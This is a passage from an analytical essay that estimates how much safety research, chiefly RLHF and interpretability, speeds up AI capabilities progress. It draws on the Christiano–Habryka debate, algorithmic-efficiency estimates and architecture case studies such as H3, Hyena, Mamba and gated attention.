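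The best documented attempt to quantify spillover from safety work concerns RLHF. Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017 to work on learning from human feedback, partly because he wanted to build more ambitious alignment methods on it. That year he tried it on an older type of language model with Radford's help, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After further work, some of its members started applying the method to OpenAI's products.

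In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, was baffled, because ChatGPT had just become a sensation and he saw RLHF as practically the only difference between it and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and he credited most of that to RLHF.

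Christiano thought the $10 billion was unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI trained it as a conversational assistant for ordinary users and made it easy to try, when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He expected that people would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 appeared. He also argued that Habryka's way of assigning credit would give equally large effects to the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leadership, the invention of the transformer and many other causes, and that these effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

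To explain his estimate, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well particular products did. The variation due to products was therefore $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of recent years, so attributing $10 billion of this to it, or 8 to 20 percent, did not seem excessive to him.

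This removed much of the disagreement. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting AI investment so broadly, and he was probably willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5 percent. They then estimated the effect in time instead of dollars. The table shows these estimates and one that Christiano added to his post much later.

| Who | What the estimate covers | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
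| Christiano | A 2–5 percent rise in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The same rise in a single year only | Less than a week |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT, all things considered | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano (later footnote) | His own part in RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

Habryka's figure was higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI spending does. He guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He worried more about additional companies joining the race than about the lost weeks.

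None of these figures comes from data, but they are consistent with the formula. A 2 to 5 percent rise in one year's investment gains four to nine days if λ is 0.5, which is close to Christiano's "less than a week". In a footnote, he puts his own contribution at a few tenths of a percent of the pace of progress. Over the four years from 2017 to 2020, 0.2 to 0.4 percent is three to six days.

The 1–4 weeks and 8–16 weeks in the table are estimates for ChatGPT rather than RLHF. Converting them to estimates for RLHF requires deciding how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explains. Habryka said at least half, which would make his estimate for RLHF at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so his estimate for RLHF must be a small part of his 1–4 weeks. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF eventually, which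 would reduce the time gained further.

### Shares of credit and effects

Christiano pointed out a mistake in his own complaint that the effects would add up to far too much. The shares of variance explained by independent causes add up to 100 percent, but their effect sizes can add up to more. If a hundred independent events each move AI investment up or down by $10 billion, many of the movements cancel, so investment typically ends up about $100 billion from its average, not $1,000 billion. Each event explains only 1 percent of the variance, even though its effect is a tenth of the typical swing.

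This helps Habryka. If products typically move investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT accounts for 0.6 to 4 percent of the variance due to products, much less than the 8 to 20 percent he had been defending. A share that small leaves room for many causes of similar size. Habryka agreed that he had done this part of the calculation slightly wrong.

Another commenter gave the example of two people who start a successful company that neither would have started without the other. Each founder's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference their absence would have made, is the whole company, so the two impacts sum to 200 percent. The commenter suggested that investment in AI might work the same way. Google might not have increased its spending if OpenAI had never shown that RLHF worked, and it might not have done so under different leadership either. OpenAI's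 demonstration and Google's leadership would then each be responsible for the whole increase.

The sum can also be below 100 percent. In the pooled formula with λ at 0.5, removing one researcher from 10,000 slows progress by only half that person's share, because the others partly make up for the loss. Adding up all 10,000 impacts gives 50 percent of the progress.

The field-size argument assigns interpretability credit for capabilities progress in proportion to its share of researchers. Someone deciding whether to do or publish interpretability research needs to know its counterfactual impact, which can be larger or smaller than that share. It is larger when an interpretability result supplies something that capabilities researchers need and lack. Most of the resulting advance then depends on both fields, so interpretability's impact is more than 1 percent even if capabilities researchers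 did 99 percent of the work.

### Later evidence on RLHF, and its bearing on small groups

A few weeks after the first exchange, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence for his side. Someone outside Microsoft guessed that the company had trained Sydney with the best available alternative to RLHF, and the result seemed commercially unviable to Habryka. Others in the discussion blamed poor training. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while two earlier models also trained without RLHF, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not.

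OpenAI's models offer a better comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with full reinforcement learning. Both started from a newer base model than GPT-3. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one from there to text-davinci-003. So the newer base model and the simpler training may account for much of what Habryka attributed to RLHF. Another commenter, however, found text-davinci-002 unimpressive at dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better.

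Two things complicate this comparison. The simpler method also relied on human ratings, so some people count it as RLHF and would credit RLHF with part of the earlier improvement too. Tests of average quality can also miss how a chatbot behaves at its worst when users try to provoke it, which matters to a company with a reputation to protect. RLHF may have helped most in those cases.

Major developers have since made training on human or AI ratings routine, so RLHF was clearly useful. But its wide adoption doesn't show how much time OpenAI's early work gained, because developers would also use a method that they could easily have invented themselves a year later.

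Even Christiano's modest estimate counts against the idea that a small group must have a small effect. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and λ at 0.5, an average researcher speeds up progress by 0.005 percent. Christiano guessed a few tenths of a percent for himself, so at 0.3 percent his *w* would be about 60. The field was smaller in those years, but if only 1,000 people were driving progress, his *w* was about 6, well above the limit of 1 that the field-size argument assumes. Habryka's figures imply a *w* that is probably higher. If the RLHF team averaged ten of 10,000 researchers over four years, we would expect a gain of less than a day from head count alone. Habryka's four to eight weeks would require a *w* of roughly 40 to 80.

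These numbers are for a project that people discussed because it had turned out to matter. Most safety projects of the same period led to nothing like ChatGPT, and an average over all of them would be much lower. RLHF was also unusually close to a product because it was meant to make models do what users wanted. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, mostly study models that someone else has trained.

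Christiano thought critics had focused on the wrong issue. In his view, the main argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all, with or without RLHF. A count of researchers by motivation would include those people under safety, even while they were doing capabilities research.

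## How much one insight can change the estimate

A single exceptional result would be enough to support the counterclaim to the field-size argument. Hobbhahn and Chan give two examples of such results in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, including the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

Hobbhahn and Chan's other example is hypothetical and comes from interpretability. Networks seem to represent far more features, such as "this text is French" or "this word is a surname", than they have neurons. Each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons instead of a neuron of its own. The patterns overlap, but only a few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere much. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes networks hard to interpret because each neuron takes part in many unrelated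 features. In the example, a breakthrough in understanding superposition could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the compute that transformers do.

They gave the tenfold figure as an illustration and did not derive it. They also thought much would depend on the kind of breakthrough. A sparse coding scheme, which extracts a list of features from a finished network, seemed less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that let people decode the features everywhere.

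### Converting efficiency gains into time

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. A discovery that cuts the necessary compute by a factor *G* all at once does the work of *t* years of ordinary progress, where *g*^*t* = *G*. Taking logarithms gives

time gained = ln *G* / ln *g*

If *g* is six, a 10 percent gain equals 19 days of progress, a twofold gain 4.6 months and a tenfold gain 15 months. The earlier example of 100 interpretability researchers among 10,000 capabilities researchers gave nine days over five years, with *w* at 1 and λ at 0.5. A single tenfold gain is about 50 times that. The pooled formula would give 15 months only if *w* were about 80.

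The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then used three families of LLaMA models, whose members differ in size but share a training method, to measure how much capability rises with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms and data. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. LLaMA 2 implies fourfold growth a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

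Anson Ho has since raised his best guess to tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He gives this figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, after trying to account for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant or a reasoner. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold, for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with much less compute without any remarkable discovery.

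The table shows the time gained under several growth rates. Its last row adds growth in compute.

| Growth per year | 10% gain | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50 days | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 32 days | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 19 days | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 15 days | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 9 days | 2.1 months | 7 months |
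| 6-fold, plus 4.1-fold growth in compute | 11 days | 2.6 months | 8.6 months |

The last row matters because capability depends on compute as well as algorithms, and developers use more compute each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Combined with sixfold algorithmic growth, this means effective compute (actual compute multiplied by efficiency) grows about 25-fold a year, so a tenfold insight brings a given capability forward by 8.6 months. The 15-month figure measures how much *algorithmic* progress the insight replaces, and it equals calendar time only if compute stays constant. The true figure may lie between the two, because Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

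Any single gain also saves less time when progress is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If a doubled pace means that efficiency grows 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, an insight that raises efficiency tenfold saves less than eight months, even if compute does not grow.

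OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 of the company's base models predict unseen code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Error also falls when a company trains with more compute, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times faster. Kaplan adds that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Still, a constant sixfold rate is a doubtful assumption for the next few years.

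The conversion also requires every leading developer to adopt the discovery at once and get the full gain at the scale of its largest models. Delays and partial adoption reduce the time gained, and a breakthrough that someone else would have made three months later cannot save 15 months.

Time depends on the logarithm of *G*, so very large gains matter less than their size suggests. Small gains can add up to more than the large ones if they are common enough. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. With *g* at six, a 1.2-fold gain is worth 37 days, so thirteen of them are worth slightly more than one tenfold gain.

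### How concentrated algorithmic progress has been

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether past progress came from many small improvements or a few large ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain in language models' compute efficiency at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they trained small transformers and removed or replaced one innovation at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network represents word order, measuring each time how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

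They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The researchers extended these trends to the compute that developers used in 2023 and arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total (log scale) |
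|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

A log scale is the right way to measure shares here because efficiency gains multiply and the time gained depends on their logarithm. On this scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of eleven years of progress, or about eight years. Not all of that gain was available at the start, since the transformer's advantage was only about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. But it is hard to find better support for the claim that one idea can contribute more than thousands of ordinary papers.

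The 352-fold figure is uncertain, though. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI complains that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. In that version the total was more than 20,000-fold, at about eight times the compute. The exact multiple depends on how steeply the LSTM's performance improves with scale, and people have tuned large LSTMs far less than large transformers. The ranking is less sensitive to this, since the transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope by 25 percent either way.

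Progress since the transformer looks less concentrated. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on many combinations of training recipe and text collection, using a representative public example of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from more careful filtering of web pages. The comparison started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the transformer itself could still have brought an enormous gain. Byrnes reaches a similar view from the published evidence and guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain. Both accounts leave out some important work, such as methods that made very large training runs stable enough to finish.

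The same experiments show that gains overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44, but the joint improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15. An innovation that produces a tenfold gain in isolation might therefore produce much less when added to what developers already do.

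Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are the best candidate for a second large jump. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That comparison exaggerates the value of the idea if developers moved their best people and most of their compute to reasoning models, but it shows that an insight can speed up progress as well as provide a one-time gain.

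Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's data similarly. The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being almost three years apart, so he concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. However, post-training covers many techniques, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

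Progress has been smoother in other areas of computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Algorithmic progress therefore isn't always concentrated in a few large steps. For language models, the evidence supports one enormous step, probably one more large one, and many moderate gains.

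Capabilities researchers took those large steps. A team at Google developed the transformer while trying to build a better translation system, and OpenAI developed reasoning models to improve performance. Both advances show how much one insight can improve capabilities, but neither was accidental.

### What heavy tails do to the expected share

Head counts still matter when a few discoveries account for most of the progress, because this alone does not raise a small field's expected share.

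Suppose that *n* interpretability researchers and *N* capabilities researchers all draw the value of their work from the same distribution. Call the value of one researcher's work *X*, and the sum over all *n* + *N* researchers *S*. Each researcher's share of progress is *X*/*S*. Nothing in the setup distinguishes one researcher from another, so everyone's expected share is the same. The shares always add up to 1, which means that each person's expected share is 1/(*n* + *N*), and for the interpretability field as a whole it is

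expected share = *n*/(*n* + *N*)

The proof requires only that no value is negative and that the total is above zero, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It holds even if the tail is so heavy that the average value is infinite, because a share can never exceed 1. Everyone is equally likely to make the largest discovery, so the chance that an interpretability researcher makes it is also *n*/(*n* + *N*). With 100 people against 10,000, the expected share and this chance are both about 1 percent.

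The tail makes a small field's contribution less certain. Suppose that five years of progress consist of ten major insights, each worth six months, and that a field with 1 percent of the researchers has a 1 percent chance of making each one. The chance that it makes at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. In the other 90.4 percent of cases, it contributes nothing. Its expected gain is a tenth of an insight, or 18 days, the same as if every researcher added a small, equal amount and λ were 1. If there are only two major insights, such as the transformer and reasoning models, the chance of making at least one falls to about 2 percent.

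Heavy tails also make it harder to learn from experience. Suppose we don't know whether interpretability researchers are exactly as likely as capabilities researchers to make a major discovery or ten times as likely. Ten major discoveries with none from interpretability would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, because the chance of that result is 91 percent if they are equally likely and 39 percent if they are ten times as likely. If progress had instead come in a thousand small steps, equally productive interpretability researchers would have made about ten of them, so finding none would be strong evidence that *w* is below 1.

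Hobbhahn and Chan drew the same lesson for individual papers. Someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too. They noted that interpretability's modest record in alignment likewise doesn't rule out a large contribution later.

### What would raise it

Interpretability's expected share of discoveries exceeds *n*/(*n* + *N*) only if each of its researchers is more likely than a capabilities researcher to make any given discovery. If each is *w* times as likely, the expected share becomes *wn*/(*wn* + *N*). With 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, *w* would have to be about 7 for interpretability to have an even chance of making at least one of ten major discoveries.

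Interpretability researchers could be much more likely to make very large discoveries without contributing much more on average. Suppose the chance that a capabilities researcher's work exceeds *x* times some minimum value is 1/*x*^2, and for an interpretability researcher it is 1/*x*^1.5, a heavier tail. The average interpretability researcher contributes only 1.5 times as much. But 10,000 capabilities researchers would expect to make one discovery worth at least 100 times the minimum, and 100 interpretability researchers would expect to make a tenth of one, so a hundredth as many people would make about a tenth as many of the largest discoveries. Even if discoveries in general are heavy-tailed, the counterclaim therefore also needs interpretability to have a heavier tail than capabilities research, or a higher chance of a large result at every size.

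Insights from interpretability could plausibly be more valuable than average. Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from a change of architecture, and they suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures rather than refinements. Someone who knew what computations a transformer performs might see a better design that other researchers would not find in thousands of experiments.

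Scale-dependence is a reason to expect less valuable insights from teams with little compute. If a new method only shows its value in large training runs, these teams may never notice it. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that such methods can even make results worse at small scales. A discovery's value also depends on how much compute others have. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which better algorithms add to capabilities only as long as developers have enough compute to use them. An interpretability team working with small models could publish such an insight, but a laboratory with far more compute would have to find out how useful it was.

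Neither reason settles how large *w* is. That depends on what interpretability research has actually contributed.

### When the variance matters

If harm is proportional to the time lost, only the expected loss matters, so losing 18 days for certain is as bad as a 10% chance of losing six months.

The certain loss and the gamble differ when harm depends on a threshold. Suppose safety researchers will finish some essential work three months before powerful AI arrives. A certain loss of 18 days still leaves them enough time, but a 9.6 percent chance of losing at least six months gives them a 9.6 percent chance of finishing too late, so the heavy tail makes the spillover worse. People who worry about heavy tails usually have this situation in mind. If the researchers have only ten days to spare, the heavy tail is better for them, because a certain loss of 18 days always makes them late, while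 the gamble gives them a 90.4 percent chance of finishing on time.

Variance also matters when researchers can look at a result before deciding whether to publish it. If nearly all of the spillover comes from one or two results, withholding those removes most of the harm and leaves the rest of the field free to publish. If the spillover is spread across a thousand small results, withholding a few papers achieves almost nothing. In the example with ten major insights, a review that caught half of the field's dangerous discoveries would cut the expected gain from 18 days to nine. Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to show high-risk work to a small circle first makes most sense when a few results account for most of the spillover.

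The benefit depends on whether reviewers can recognise the rare important result. One commenter under their post doubted that anyone could, and expected a result's importance to become clear only years after publication, once the field had worked out how to use it. Small experiments are an unreliable guide because a method's value can change with scale. They also produce false alarms. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A cautious reviewer without access to large training runs could therefore hold back harmless work and still let the important result through.

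## What interpretability has contributed to capabilities so far

The field-size argument holds only if the spillover weight *w* is 1 or less. In 2023 there was little evidence about the size of *w*, and people argued mostly from their ideas of how discoveries happen. Since then, several teams have built architectures that draw on findings about models' internals, and companies have released models that use some of these architectures.

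### Arguments for a high and a low weight

Lucius, a contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, gave the most direct argument for a high *w*. Like Hobbhahn and Chan, he thought that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it roughly in proportion. He doubted that the theory of neural networks has separate branches for building strong systems and for aiming them, and compared it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. He also thought that researchers had found current architectures mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork", and saw little sign that these architectures were close to the limit of what the hardware and data allow. If large improvements remain, people who understand networks are well placed to find them.

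Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar prediction about the long run in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected it to find such insights before it had improved safety enough to change the outcome, and thought it would have to start working in private before then. On this view, *w* is low now but will rise before most of the safety benefit arrives.

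A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought interpretability was already useful for capabilities in 2023. The commenter argued that someone trying to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible would want to hire Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, and would find interpretability work more promising than at least 95 percent of academic machine learning. That is a low standard, which interpretability researchers could easily meet while still contributing far less than the people who design architectures.

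The same commenter expected that a survey of top machine-learning researchers would rank some of Olah's publications among the most useful reading for engineers. A sceptic offered an even bet that none would be among the ten most mentioned. The commenter asked for two-to-one odds because the top ten was a high bar, so even they thought that none of the publications would probably make it. This kind of influence is hard to trace. Many university courses use Olah's illustrated explanations, which may have improved the intuitions of people who later made capability advances, much as a good linear algebra textbook does.

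The case for a low *w* rests partly on how hard it is to improve training by accident, and partly on where past advances came from. The designers of the transformer wanted a network that could process a whole text in parallel, which suits modern chips. Researchers found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text by training many models and comparing the results. This was the second-largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Neither advance required knowing what a trained network computes internally.

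Stephen Casper, another researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to understand, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, tend to make them worse at their tasks. He allowed for exceptions, including some architectures.

Lucius and Soares disagree with the sceptics less than it seems, because they are mainly predicting what will happen once interpretability works, while the sceptics are describing a period when it mostly didn't. The cases since 2022 give some idea of how much has changed.

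### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The best-known case is induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) presents evidence that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The paper studies the mechanism directly in the weights of small models. Large models were too complicated for this, so it identifies their induction heads by their copying behaviour.

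The first people to use this finding for capabilities were looking for an alternative to attention that needed less compute. Attention compares every word with every other, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so their compute grows almost in proportion to length. But in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

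"Hungry Hungry Hippos" compared small attention models with two existing state space models on two toy tasks that Anthropic researchers had linked to in-context learning. In the first, the model is given a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker reappears at the end, the model has to produce the symbol that followed it the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model is given several pairs of keys and values and has to produce the value for one of the keys. The attention models scored 100 percent on both tasks. The state space models scored 36 and 7 percent on the first and 86 and 78 percent on the second.

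Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked the ability to remember a word that follows a particular event and to compare words across the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One of its components keeps the most recent words, and another can hold information for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs with other signals from the text lets H3 compare words. H3 scored 100 and 99.8 percent on the toy tasks.

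The next test used real text. The table shows perplexity for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer, attention in every layer | 20.6 | – |

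On its own, H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer by one point. But a hybrid using the older Gated State Spaces design also beat the transformer, by only 0.2 points less. So most of the H3 hybrid's advantage came from mixing the two kinds of layer, which did not depend on the work on induction heads.

Fu and colleagues scaled their hybrid to 2.7 billion parameters, where it had lower perplexity than a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. To train at this scale, they also needed a new algorithm, unrelated to interpretability, for running state space models efficiently on GPUs.

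In *Hyena Hierarchy*, published two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the toy tasks, which they called mechanistic interpretability benchmarks, to longer texts and larger vocabularies. They used the tasks to identify which properties of attention mattered, then built a layer called Hyena that had those properties but needed less computation. At 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20 percent less training compute. If that reduction had held for leading models, it would have equaled about 45 days of progress, assuming efficiency grows sixfold a year.

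The earlier results for H3 and Hyena did not hold up well even at small scale. In December 2023, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, who included some of the researchers behind those models, trained 17 models on the same data for *Zoology*. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. The new comparison used a more modern transformer, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results.

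On average, 82 percent of the gap came from words that a model could predict by recalling an earlier association, which was the ability the toy tasks were supposed to test. These words made up only 6.4 percent of the text. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model 20 times its size. The toy tasks had been too easy because they required looking up a single item from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many lookups at varying distances. Arora and colleagues designed a harder version of the task and found that adding a little attention, applied only where the text needed it, closed 97.4 percent of the gap.

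The H3 and Hyena teams credited interpretability. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post about H3, the Hyena team wrote that its work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers. That credit is generous, since the associative recall task is much older than the work on induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace it back to 1969, and the H3 team cited a 2016 paper for it. Interpretability's contribution was evidence that the task mattered for modern language models.

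### Chan's reply and the hybrids of 2025 and 2026

The post about H3 said that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but that H3 had made its author take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously. Lawrence Chan didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much. He and Hobbhahn had written their post partly because they were worried about H3, but he said that authors had credited interpretability with capability advances before. As far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or led to real progress that persisted with scaling. He cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more compute usually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

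Chan cautioned that his own evidence, the disappointing results of H3 and Hyena, is hardly evidence of a low *w*. Few capability advances last, so we learn little from each failure, and a single success could have a very large impact.

Tri Dao, who had worked on both H3 and Hyena, continued this line of research with Albert Gu in *Mamba*, published in December 2023. Earlier state space models applied the same update to every word, so they couldn't keep information from some words and ignore others. Gu and Dao (2023) made the update depend on the word itself and explained the idea with two toy tasks, one of which was the induction-heads task. They also reused part of H3's design. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast.

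Later designs addressed the same weakness. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which can clear its memory and can correct the value stored under a particular key instead of adding a new value to it. It beat Mamba's successor, Mamba2, in nine of eleven retrieval tests. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, refined it into Kimi Delta Attention. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the main change is that the model can forget some parts of its memory faster than others, whereas Gated DeltaNet fades the whole memory at one rate.

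By 2025 companies were releasing models with such layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Nemotron Nano 2 and Nemotron 3 Nano combine Mamba layers with attention, and the Allen Institute for AI followed with Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites all four models. Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Super, which *HydraHead* (2026) cites, is a hybrid meant for agents. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, combines Gated DeltaNet with attention.

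Chan's claim that no such advance had persisted with scaling is out of date, though it was reasonable in 2023. One family of architectures, whose designers used tests from interpretability research, has since been used in models much larger than H3 and Hyena. The prediction that these architectures would not become the state of the art is harder to assess. The released hybrids, which keep some ordinary attention, are open models somewhat behind the best ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and those companies don't disclose the architectures of their leading models. The hybrids' main advantage is that they process long texts more efficiently.

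Interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit for state space models such as Mamba. These models grew out of work on signals and control theory, and Gu and Dao relate their mechanism to the gates in older recurrent networks. Mamba also depended on an efficient algorithm for graphics chips, because the change that made it better at language ruled out the fast method its predecessors used. Research on induction heads helped Mamba's designers recognise which failures mattered.

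### Attention sinks and gated attention

Attention sinks are a more recent case, with a shorter route from observation to product. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant in the text must still put its attention somewhere. Models learn to put much of it on the first word, whatever that word is. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023, and others have studied it since.

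Each attention head in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, has a learned number in its calculation that lets it attend to nothing in the text. This is a clear example of a finding about internal behaviour affecting the architecture of a released model, although the change's effect on performance is not public.

Alibaba's Qwen team found a different solution. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. A gate is a small learned component that multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, controlling how much gets through. Placing a gate directly after each head's attention calculation worked best. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by two points. Adding a similar number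 of parameters elsewhere lowered perplexity only to 5.95. The gates slowed the model by less than 2 percent, and training became more stable.

The team then examined why this worked. In the original model, the first word received 46.7 percent of all attention on average. With the gates it received 4.8 percent, because a head's gate could now close when its output wasn't useful. The gated models also performed better on texts longer than those they had trained on, gaining more than 10 points on one benchmark. Alibaba used this form of attention in Qwen3-Next.

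The order of events matters for *w*. Qiu and colleagues found the best gate by trial and error, in a systematic search with models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then analysed the attention patterns to explain the result. Few interpretability teams could have paid for that search. The explanation may still help other developers decide whether the change suits their own models.

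### DeepSeek's Engram

Engram, which DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026, is the closest research on model internals has come to motivating a large architectural change. When a transformer reads a name made of several words, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", it needs several layers to work out whom the name refers to. Interpretability researchers had observed this by reading out what a model represents at each layer. The Engram paper, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026), cites such findings and describes the process as one that uses a lot of computation to rebuild a table that never changes.

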